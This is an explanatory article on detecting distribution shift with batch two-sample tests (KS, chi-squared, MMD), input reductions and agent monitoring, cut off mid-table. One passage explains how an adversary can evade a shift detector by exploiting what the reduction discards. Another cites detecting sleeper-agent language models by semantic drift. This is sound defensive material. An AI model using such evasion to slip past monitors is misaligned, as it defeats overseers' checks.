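# Detecting distribution shift in deployment with two-sample tests on batches of data

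## What it means to test a whole batch for shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and check a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Accuracy measured on the development data carries over to deployment only to the extent that the two sets of data are alike. A batch test for shift is a statistical test of whether a set of recent inputs differs from a stored set from the development period by more than chance would explain. The same test can be run on a model's outputs or on an AI agent's episodes, which are complete runs of the agent at its task.

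Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts whether an inpatient will die within two weeks. Suppose a hospital uses a model of this kind and a nursing home opens nearby, so people in their eighties make up a larger share of its admissions. None of these patients is unusual, since the records used to build the model include plenty of 84-year-olds with pneumonia. But if the model is less accurate for older patients than for younger ones, its overall accuracy falls, even though a doctor who read the new charts one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

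A batch of admissions can give strong evidence of a shift even when each patient's chart gives very little. Suppose 20% of patients were over 80 during development and 30% are now. One 84-year-old is very weak evidence of the change, because a patient over 80 is only one and a half times as likely under the new mix as under the old. But in a batch of 200 admissions, the old mix would give about 40 patients over 80, with a standard deviation of just under 6, and the new mix would give about 60. Under the old mix, fewer than one batch in a thousand would contain 60 or more.

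Hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to this kind of change in the patient population, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of lung-sound software.

### The vocabulary of a test

The source distribution is the distribution of the data on which developers built and validated the model. The target distribution is the one that deployment data now come from. Only samples from these distributions are available. The reference sample is stored source data that the developers kept out of training, and the batch is the set of recent deployment data under test. Models tend to be more confident on their training examples than on new ones, so comparing the batch with training data could falsely indicate a shift.

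A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write this in *Failing Loudly* as p(x) = q(x), where p is the source distribution, q is the target distribution and x is an input. The test computes a single number from the two samples, called the test statistic, which grows as the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The test reports a shift when the p-value falls below a significance level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. In the example of the ageing ward, the p-value for 60 patients aged over 80 would be below 0.001, provided the reference sample is large enough to estimate the original 20% precisely.

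A p-value of 0.03 means that if the distribution had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear three times in a hundred. It is not the probability that nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one independent test a week at the 0.05 level should therefore expect two or three false alarms in a year without any shift. A small p-value also does not show that the shift is large or that it harms the model, because with enough data even a trivial difference produces one.

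A test can go wrong by raising a false alarm (a type I error) or by missing a real shift (a type II error). The significance level is the accepted probability of a false alarm, and power is the probability of detecting a real shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, estimated the false-alarm rate and power using 130,486 photographs of the retina. When they repeatedly drew both samples from the source data, roughly the intended 5% of comparisons raised an alarm. They then measured power by drawing one sample from shifted data instead. Their best test detected a shift towards lower-quality images in 14% of batches of 10 and 96% of batches of 200, so a small batch may pass even when the data have shifted.

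A designer can bound the rate of false alarms whatever the source distribution is, but can guarantee power only against changes of at least some stated size. This is because, as Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) point out in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, for any batch size there are pairs of distributions so close together that a batch of that size will usually fail to separate them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, conclude that controlling false alarms should come first, and add that very mild shifts usually do less damage when a detector misses them. The point about mild shifts is a rule of thumb, because a change confined to a small group of patients can be mild for the distribution as a whole and still be serious for that group.

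### Judging a batch and judging an input

Out-of-distribution detection, a related field, tests inputs one at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on a single input. A function scores the input, and if the score falls below a threshold, the test treats the input as coming from outside the source distribution.

The judgement on a single input and the judgement on a batch can disagree in either direction. If one patient in a thousand arrives with severe hypothermia, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year will treat about twenty of them. Each is an outlier, but the distribution hasn't shifted, because it already includes rare events. A shifted batch may also contain no unusual inputs. Koch and colleagues call the typical case a subgroup shift, in which a model validated on a varied population ends up serving mainly one part of it. Their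 model for grading diabetic eye disease detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity. Moving it to a clinic with different patients would change how many cases it missed. But every photograph from that clinic would resemble photographs in the source data, so an outlier detector, which looks for images that are improbable under the source distribution, would find none.

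*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a paper on defence against manipulated inputs, cites a proof that perfect detection on single inputs requires a gap between the sets of values that the two distributions can produce. There is no such gap when a ward's patients get older on average, so a test on single patients cannot detect that shift perfectly.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) ran single-image detectors and batch tests on the same shift. They trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Single-image detectors set to flag 95% of the new photographs also flagged 83% to 88% of the old ones. The batch tests used windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs. They mostly improved as the window grew, though one already had a high detection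 rate at 16. Those rates were measured only on shifted windows, so they don't show how often the same tests would flag unshifted ones.

One compromise is to score each input separately and then pool the scores. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with two easily computed measures of a classifier's uncertainty. They compared each measure's average in the window with its average in the source data and found that this method can miss changes in the population. One reason is that it cannot detect a shift that leaves average uncertainty unchanged.

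Batch tests, however, can miss individual bad inputs. One corrupted scan among 200 good ones barely changes the test statistic, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution. Batch tests also have to wait for data when inputs arrive one at a time. *One Stone, Two Birds* suggests holding them in a queue until enough have arrived, for instance 50. A system that has to refuse individual dangerous inputs therefore needs a per-input detector as well.

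### Three ways for the data to change

The label y is the true answer that the model tries to predict. The joint distribution p(x, y) of the data factors as either p(y | x) p(x) or p(x | y) p(y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution and sorts the kinds of shift by which factor changes.

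In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the patients on the ward get older on average, but an 84-year-old with a given set of test results is as likely to die as before.

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it classifies 5% of a week's X-rays as pneumonia. More patients have pneumonia in January, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

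In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, a new treatment might halve the death rate among patients whose charts look like last year's. Many authors call this concept drift or real drift, and call a change in p(x) virtual drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also use "concept shift" for a change in p(x | y) with p(y) fixed, in problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. That variant usually changes p(x) too. Below, concept shift means a change in p(y | x) alone.

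Labels often arrive late (the outcomes the Toronto model predicts can take up to two weeks to occur), so it matters which of these changes unlabelled inputs can reveal. Covariate shift is visible in principle, since it is a change in the inputs. Label shift is nearly always visible too, because p(x) is a mixture of the distributions p(x | y), weighted by p(y), and new weights normally give a new mixture. The model's predictions alone are often enough to show it. If a share π of patients are ill, and the classifier flags a fraction s of ill patients and a fraction f of healthy ones, then it flags a share sπ + f(1 − π) of all patients. Under label shift s and f stay fixed, so this share changes whenever π does, unless s = f, in which case the classifier cannot tell the ill from the healthy. Lipton and colleagues prove the general version for any number of classes. It requires that every label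 in the target data also occurs in the source data, and that the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each predicted label, is invertible.

A test on unlabelled data cannot detect concept shift, a change in p(y | x), if p(x) stays the same. The distribution of anything computed from x, including the model's outputs, then stays the same too, so the alarm rate remains at the significance level however large the batch. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, confirmed this on synthetic streams, where a detector that compared only inputs found a covariate shift within 1,000 samples but missed every concept shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a label-free detector can still catch a change in p(y | x) if p(x) changes too.

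An alarm on unlabelled inputs also does not identify the kind of shift behind it. Tasche (2023) observes that two joint distributions with the same input distribution cannot be told apart from inputs alone, so the analyst must either make an assumption, usually about what causes what, or collect labels. If January's jump in the pneumonia detector is label shift, the detector's predictions still reflect August's low base rate, and Lipton and colleagues would suspect that the true prevalence is above 5%. If it is covariate shift, p(y | x) has not changed and there is no outdated base rate to correct for.

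### From data stream to response

Two-sample testing is much older than machine learning. In 2004, Kifer and colleagues applied it to data streams by repeatedly comparing a fixed reference window with a window that slides forward over the newest data. They ran several pairs of windows at once, because short windows catch sudden large changes and long ones catch small changes that last. Research on dataset shift developed separately and under many names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace the term "dataset shift" to a 2009 book edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and found that others called the same idea "changing environments" or "fracture points". Rabanser and colleagues combined the two lines of work for image data, using neural networks to condense the images and standard tests to compare the results.

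In practice, the steps follow a fixed order. You collect a batch, reduce its dimensionality, test it, decide whether the data has shifted, and respond. Subasri and colleagues collected their batches with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, because the average stay in their hospitals was just under two weeks. The choice of window affected the result. Testing all the pandemic patients together showed no shift, but the rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

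The next step is to reduce each input to a few numbers, called its representation. The Toronto team replaced 91 clinical variables per patient with the outputs of a classifier trained on source data. Any such reduction can lose the change it is meant to preserve. A batch of only men has a different distribution from a mixed one, yet the team's detector found no significant shift by sex, perhaps because the classifier's outputs depend little on it. Checking each variable separately doesn't solve the problem. Clinical teams typically do this, according to *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying dataset shift, and they miss changes in how variables occur together, such as a weaker link between age and blood pressure when the distribution of each is unchanged.

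The test computes a distance between the two reduced samples and converts it into a p-value. Hinder and colleagues treat this conversion as a separate stage because the size of a raw distance depends on the method and the data. Comparing the p-value with the significance level then gives the decision, which is only as good as the rule set beforehand.

People do most of the work after an alarm. Under European rules for medical devices, as Koch and colleagues describe them, the manufacturer looks for the cause, reconsiders the balance of benefit and risk, and corrects the product if necessary, though often no correction is needed. Few manufacturers seem ready for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration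 had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The right correction depends on the kind of shift. In Oda's experiments, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy on one stream from 60% to 86%, while retraining after a covariate shift used 2,000 labels for a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Labels were needed to tell the two apart. When they arrived 1,000 samples late, detection of concept shift was delayed by exactly 1,000 samples, but detection of covariate shift was not delayed.

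## Reducing inputs to a few numbers before testing

A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 numbers, and a batch may contain only a few hundred X-rays. Two-sample tests work in any number of dimensions, but they tend to lose power as the dimension grows. Most detectors therefore begin with a reduction, a fixed function that turns each input into a shorter list of numbers, called its representation. This function strongly affects which shifts a detector can find.

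### Why tests on raw inputs lose power

Many tests use the distances between pairs of inputs. Suppose the pixels of an image vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises the average of a single pixel by 1. With 10 pixels, the squared distance averages 20 between two source images and 21 between a source image and a target image, with a standard deviation of about 9 in both cases. With 3,072 pixels, the averages are 6,144 and 6,145, and the standard deviation is about 157. The shift is the same size and would be equally easy to detect for anyone who knew which pixel to check, but the other 3,071 pixels add only noise to the distances.

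Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, worked out the effect for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is a distance between two distributions, which a test estimates by scoring the similarity of pairs of points with a function called a kernel. For two bell-shaped distributions whose means lie a distance δ apart, they found approximately

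MMD² ≈ δ² / (e σ² (d + 2)),

where σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate, d is the number of dimensions and e is about 2.718. If δ equals σ, MMD² is about 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000. The formula assumes a kernel whose width matches the typical distance between points, which is the best choice in this case. With a much narrower kernel, MMD² falls exponentially with d.

Kernel tests can also lose power as the dimension grows, although many researchers had believed they were immune. One reason for this belief was a theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the dimension. But MMD itself can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, which makes a difference harder to detect even when the error stays the same. Another reason was that some simulations shifted the mean of every coordinate, so each added dimension also added evidence. Reddi and colleagues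 argue that a fair comparison holds constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one sample gives for one distribution over the other. When they did this, power fell with dimension in all their examples, though they don't regard the general question as settled.

Some real shifts resemble the easier simulations. For example, a dimmer camera changes every pixel, so a test on raw images may detect the change fairly easily. Reducing the inputs first can help more when the change is confined to a small part of the image or to a subtle pattern across it. Text has a similar problem, because counting how often each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary appears turns each document into 50,000 numbers, nearly all zero.

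### Projections and autoencoders

Principal components analysis (PCA) takes an input as a list of numbers and returns its coordinates along a few directions. The training data vary most along the first direction, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues used PCA to reduce each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, from 3,072 numbers to 32, keeping roughly 80% of the variance. A test on those 32 numbers cannot detect a shift that appears only in the discarded variance.

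PCA's directions should be estimated from data other than the reference sample. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, estimated 64 components from 2,000 reference X-rays and tested 200 of the same X-rays against new ones. They acknowledge that this leaves some dependence between fitting and testing, and they checked its effect by running the whole procedure on unshifted data, where it raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

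A sparse random projection also returns weighted sums of the input's numbers, but it draws the weights at random instead of estimating them. Most weights are zero, and the others are plus or minus a constant. In the usual version, a weight is nonzero with probability 1/√D, where D is the length of the input, so each output for a CIFAR-10 photograph is a sum of about 55 values with random signs. This is very fast and needs no training data, but it can miss a local change. With 32 sums, a given value has about a 56% chance of being left out of all of them, in which case a shift in that value alone has no effect on the representation.

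Random projection can still be worthwhile despite the information it loses. In simulations in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011), a test on projected data outperformed competing tests, including MMD, under the conditions identified by the paper's theory. A test on a single projection can miss a weak shift if the draw is unlucky, so *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) combines the results from several projections.

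*Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026), which learns its projections from the data, includes a proof that the true distance between the two projected distributions never falls when more dimensions are kept. But the test has only an estimate of that distance, which gets noisier as dimensions are added. According to the paper, the differences in high-dimensional data often sit in a few coordinates, so its method favours projections that use only a few of them.

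An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input to a short list of numbers (32 in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues), and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt input as close as possible to the original. To detect shift, the developer discards the decoder and runs two-sample tests on the encoder's output. Unlike PCA, an encoder can transform the data nonlinearly, so it can summarise curved patterns.

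An untrained autoencoder has the same encoder with random weights, which makes it a nonlinear random projection. In the same experiments, it detected shift slightly better overall than the trained autoencoder when the test used all 32 numbers jointly. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs well doesn't guarantee that it will be good for detecting shift.

### Using the deployed classifier as the reduction

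A developer who already has a classifier can use its outputs as the representation. The softmax vector contains one probability per class, so a ten-class classifier turns each image into ten numbers that sum to one. The hard label keeps only the most probable class. If blurred images lower a classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing its decisions, only the softmax vectors change.

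Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift detection (BBSD), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Its guarantee applies to label shift and extends the formula for ill and healthy patients to any number of classes. Since the prediction ŷ depends on the label y only through the input, the chance of each prediction for a given label stays fixed. Adding up over the labels gives the distribution of predictions in the target data:

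q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y).

This is a set of linear equations, one for each possible prediction, whose coefficients are the entries of the classifier's confusion matrix. If that matrix is invertible, different label distributions always produce different distributions of predictions. So the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the distribution of labels does, provided that every label in the target data also occurs in the source data.

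A classifier might predict "positive" for 90% of truly positive cases and 20% of truly negative ones. When half the cases are truly positive, it predicts "positive" for 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55% of all cases. If the true share of positives rises to 70%, the predicted share rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 69%. A 20-point change in the labels therefore produces a 14-point change in the predictions. The ratio is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, whatever the size of the change. The predicted share is wrong both times, but a batch test needs only the difference. The true share can also be calculated from the predicted share: (69% − 20%) / 0.7 = 70%.

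A poor classifier still satisfies the theorem but makes the change harder to detect. With rates of 60% and 50% instead of 90% and 20%, the same 20-point change would appear as a 2-point change. For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how much the matrix can shrink a change in the worst case. Labelled source data are enough to estimate it. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained for one pass through the data had a lower value and much less power to detect a missing digit than one trained for five passes.

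The confusion matrix is not invertible if the classifier cannot separate two classes. For example, a model may have separate labels for viral and bacterial pneumonia, but its predictions may have the same distribution for both diseases. If an outbreak then replaces bacterial cases with the same number of viral ones, the overall distribution of predictions does not change. A matrix computed from hard labels is also not invertible if a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. Softmax vectors may solve this second problem, because the classifier can give the rare class a higher average probability on its true members than on other inputs, even if it never ranks that class first. Otherwise, the developer can merge classes, but the test then cannot detect changes within the merged group.

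For shifts other than label shift, the guarantee holds in only one direction. A change in the distribution of outputs implies a change in the inputs, but the inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs. With hard labels, for example, all the inputs could be different while each predicted class still receives the same share of them. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless found that tests on softmax vectors did best overall across many kinds of artificial shift, most of which broke the theorem's assumption.

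### Embeddings from pretrained models

A pretrained model can reduce each input to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs the model treats as similar. The developer leaves the model's weights fixed. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026), for instance, uses the image model DINOv2 for pictures and the language model GPT-2 for scientific papers, and gets 768 numbers per input from each. It then divides the distance the average embedding has moved by the typical distance of a source embedding from the source average. A value of 1 means that the average has moved as far as individual source embeddings typically lie from the source average.

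Embeddings can reveal changes that are hard to see in the images. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, a dataset designed to match it as closely as possible, and found a clear shift. But a 768-number embedding is still large for a small batch, so some detectors reduce it again with PCA. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) kept the first 32 components.

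That study compared encoders on X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Encoders trained on labels were worse at detecting subtle changes than self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. When the share of women in one set of chest X-rays fell from 44% to 25%, neither the encoder of the pneumonia classifier nor one trained to label everyday photographs detected the change reliably, even in large batches. This is probably because training on labels favors features that help predict those labels, so other information can be lost. The developer may not need a medical model, since a self-supervised encoder trained on everyday photographs sometimes beat one trained on the same kind of medical image as those being tested.

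Pretrained models also differ in what they preserve. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and DINOv3 on images alone. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes CLIP's 768 numbers as encoding meaning and DINOv3's 1,024 as capturing visual structure and low-level patterns. In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), the same small alterations to 15 images moved DINOv2's features by a cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18, but moved those of a small version of CLIP, which divides each image into a coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, by only about 0.05. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) also found CLIP weak at locating fine defects in manufactured objects. A developer worried about a scratched lens would do better with a DINO model, but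 CLIP may be enough to detect a change in what the pictures show.

With text, the choice of representation can reverse the result. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much human writing and matched machine writing drift over time. The human text drifted more in 68% to 80% of comparisons on average when drift was measured with embeddings of meaning and with scores for thought and emotion, but in only 22% to 26% when it was measured with weighted word counts. People changed their subjects more, while the models changed their vocabulary more. Both measurements can be right, so an alarm, or the absence of one, applies only to the representation used in the test.

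A newer approach embeds a whole dataset at once. *TabMF* (2026) does this for tabular data. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the source and target embeddings had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. Nine tasks is a small sample, and the distance alone is not a test because it has no significance level.

### Shifts that disappear in the reduction

All the projections and classifier outputs above send many different inputs to the same representation, so a test on the representations cannot detect some shifts. In particular, a reduction fitted to source data can miss changes in features that were constant in that data. Suppose that the top left corner is pure black in every X-ray used to fit a PCA, and that a new scanner prints a white label there. Those pixels never varied, so every principal component that captures any variance gives them zero weight,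 and an X-ray has the same component scores with the label as without it. Although no X-ray with the label could have come from the source distribution, the test cannot detect the change, however large the batch.

Badea and colleagues constructed shifts in the internal features of two public chest X-ray classifiers that left the outputs unchanged. The last layer of each classifier computes its outputs from 1,024 features, which can move in 1,013 independent directions without changing any output. The team moved the features along one such direction by three different amounts in each model. A test on the features, reduced to 64 principal components, raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the outputs raised none. The team then chose a direction that also left the 64 components unchanged, and the feature test missed all six cases.

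Rabanser and colleagues accept that shifts hidden by the reduction are trivial to construct, but they speculate that such shifts may be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary. This is plausible for shifts that the reduction hides completely. A new scanner or a new population changes many things at once, and a natural change would have to avoid every direction that the reduction keeps. When Badea and colleagues blurred, darkened or rotated X-rays, about 87% of the resulting movement in the features, measured by squared length, typically had no effect on the five outputs they studied. The other 13% was more than 25 times the share that a random direction would have given.

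A shift can also go unnoticed when the reduction preserves part of it, if that part is too small to detect with the batch size used. In the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on a classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Nobody had designed those changes to evade a detector. Classifier outputs are the most prone to this problem because they are meant to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

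Language models only partly avoid this problem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost surely gives any two different prompts different internal states at the last token, the last piece of text it reads. If no two inputs share a representation, any change in the distribution of inputs also changes the distribution of representations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the difference is, and a test on a finite batch may miss a tiny one. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, and applying PCA afterwards discards information again.

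An adversary who knows the reduction can exploit what it discards. If the test uses hard labels, the attacker can send any images that the classifier labels in the usual proportions. If it uses a PCA with 32 components, the attacker can add any pattern orthogonal to those components, which leaves 3,040 of the 3,072 dimensions free. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out changes outside the representation. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method does not defend against worst-case attacks. In large batches, they often detected images altered to fool the classifier, but those alterations were not designed to evade the detector.

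The defender can make the attack harder by drawing a new random projection after the batch arrives, since the attacker cannot have prepared for it. Training a new classifier to separate the batch from the reference sample has a similar effect. Neither helps if the attacker alters only a few inputs, because batch tests tend to miss those.

### Observations, features and actions of an agent

With an agent, we can test the observations it receives, the features its network computes from them, or the actions it chooses. As long as the agent stays the same, the features and actions are reductions of what it has observed, with some randomness added if it samples its actions. A test on observations can therefore find shifts that the other two miss, but it also raises more alarms about changes that don't affect the agent's behaviour. If a warehouse repaints its floor, a robot's camera images change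 even if it drives exactly as before.

A robot's actions are much simpler to test than its images, since it may have only a few options at a junction. The probabilities it assigns to those options correspond to a classifier's softmax vector, and the action it takes corresponds to a hard label. But action frequencies can hide serious errors. Suppose half the junctions call for a left turn and half for a right, and new lighting makes the robot misread every sign. It now goes the wrong way each time but still turns left half the time. A test on actions alone would miss the change, while a test on the images could detect the new lighting. A test on (junction, action) pairs would show the error directly.

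The BBSD argument applies only partly to an agent's actions. If "label" means the kind of situation the agent is in, and each kind still produces the same observations as before, then the action frequencies are again weighted sums over the kinds of situation. But if an agent has three possible actions and faces five kinds of situation, there are always some changes in how often each kind occurs that leave the action frequencies the same.

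Internal features lie between the two. In the chest X-ray experiments of Badea and colleagues, which involve no agent, a test on features raised an alarm in 97% of cases across the blurred, darkened and otherwise altered images, and a test on outputs did so in 52%. But when the team moved the features in two further networks just enough to raise every output by a fixed amount, the output test detected all four of the larger changes and the feature test detected none. The movement was small compared with the ordinary variation of the features but large compared with that of the outputs.

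It therefore makes sense to test both. Roschewitz and colleagues did so for their medical images, with a stricter threshold for each test to keep the combined false-alarm rate down, and this approach performed best overall. If developers update the agent's network, its features may change even if its behaviour does not, so they have to run the new network on the stored observations before they can compare features.

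For an agent that reads and writes text, an action may be a whole message, which must also be reduced to numbers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) converts each response of a language model to 384 numbers with a sentence encoder and measures its distance from the average of known safe responses. That method judges one response at a time, but a batch test could use the same numbers. Internal features are available for every token, but Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) warn in *ASK-NN* that neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another, which violates the independence that standard tests assume. Using a single vector for each episode avoids treating the tokens of one long message as hundreds of independent samples.

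## The two-sample tests and how each reaches a verdict

After the reduction, each input is a short list of numbers. A two-sample test combines the lists from the reference sample and the batch into one statistic, then compares it with the values that chance alone would produce. For some statistics, those values are already known, so the computer only has to look up a threshold. For others, it estimates them from the data, usually by shuffling. In the formulas below, m is the number of points in the reference sample, k is the number in the batch, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation.

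### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of single numbers. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of the reference sample at or below z, and F_q(z) the share of the batch at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

Suppose a classifier's top probability was 0.8 or lower for 10% of the reference X-rays but for 35% of this week's. D is then at least 0.25. When both samples come from the same continuous distribution, the distribution of D depends only on the sample sizes m and k, so the same thresholds work for every continuous variable. With a batch of 200 and a much larger reference sample, D exceeds about 0.096 by chance in 5% of batches, and 0.25 is far above that threshold.

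Running a test on every dimension increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of unshifted batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests d, so the detector reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/d. The probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm probabilities, so the overall rate stays at or below α. This holds even when the dimensions depend on one another, as softmax outputs do because they sum to one.

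For a batch of 200, the correction raises the threshold on D only from 0.096 for one dimension to about 0.134 for 32 dimensions, and to 0.171 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The corrected tests can still easily detect a large change in one dimension, but they may miss a small change spread over many. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that corrected KS tests did about as well overall as tests on all dimensions jointly.

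A less strict alternative to Bonferroni is to control the false discovery rate. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, a documentation page for the open-source library Alibi Detect, lists both options. The usual procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/d, the next smallest with 2α/d, and so on, so several fairly small p-values can raise an alarm together when none would alone. Its guarantee requires some assumptions about how the dimensions depend on one another.

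The KS test is best at detecting changes in the middle of a distribution, because F_p and F_q both have to start at 0 and end at 1, which leaves little room for a gap at the extremes. When shifts in rare events are critical, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which gives the tails more weight.

Testing dimensions separately can miss a change in how they vary together. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used five families of artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. KS tests on each variable, including the label, found the change in every stream of three families and in no stream of the other two. Tests on all variables jointly found it in all five families. In the two families that the KS tests missed, the dependence between the variables had changed, but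 the distribution of each variable on its own had changed little.

Identifier columns cause the opposite problem. An order number that rises over time, for instance, takes entirely new values in each batch, so D is close to 1 even if no other column has shifted. Pullu and colleagues ran the test on a product-ranking table from the online retailer Trendyol with identifier columns left in, and it raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not they had added a shift.

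### Chi-squared on predicted classes

Hard labels have no natural order, so a KS test does not suit them. The chi-squared test compares how often each class occurs in the two samples. It starts from a table with one row per sample and one column per class, and works out the count E that each cell would have if both samples had the same class proportions. With O for the observed count, the statistic is

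X² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

summed over all cells.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 reference X-rays as pneumonia and 34 of 200 new ones. Overall, it flags 134 of 1,200, or 11.2%, so the expected counts are 111.7 in the reference sample and 22.3 in the new batch. All four counts, including the two for unflagged X-rays, differ from their expected values by 11.7, which gives an X² of 8.2. If nothing has changed, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the 5% threshold is 3.84. The p-value here is about 0.004, so the test reports a shift.

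This is a natural test for label shift. But hard labels don't show changes in confidence, and Rabanser and colleagues found the test less sensitive at every batch size than KS tests on the same classifier's softmax outputs. The approximation also becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, and the usual rule of thumb is a minimum of five. If a class makes up 1% of predictions, its expected count in a batch of 50 is 0.5, so the developer should merge rare classes beforehand or get the p-value by shuffling.

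### Maximum mean discrepancy and shuffling

Maximum mean discrepancy tests all dimensions jointly. Its kernel κ typically scores similarity from 1 for identical points down to almost 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, a reference point is on average as similar to a batch point as to another reference point. The usual unbiased estimate, for reference points x and batch points y, is

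MMD² = Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ κ(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (k(k − 1)) − 2 Σ κ(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mk),

where the first two sums leave out the similarity of a point to itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the batch, minus twice the average between them.

Suppose the reference sample is 0 and 1, the batch is 3 and 4, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²). The two points in each sample have a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.368. The four similarities between the samples average 0.005, so MMD² is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.005, or about 0.73.

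To judge whether 0.73 is large, we need to know what values the statistic would take by chance if there had been no shift. These values depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data, so a permutation test estimates them by shuffling which points are labeled "reference" and which are labeled "batch". If there has been no shift, the pooled points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, so each shuffled labeling was as likely as the real one. The test recalculates the statistic for other labelings, and the p-value is the share of labelings, counting the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the one observed.

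Four points can form only three distinct pairs of pairs:

| Division | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} (the real one) | 0.368 and 0.368 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0.189 | −0.38 |
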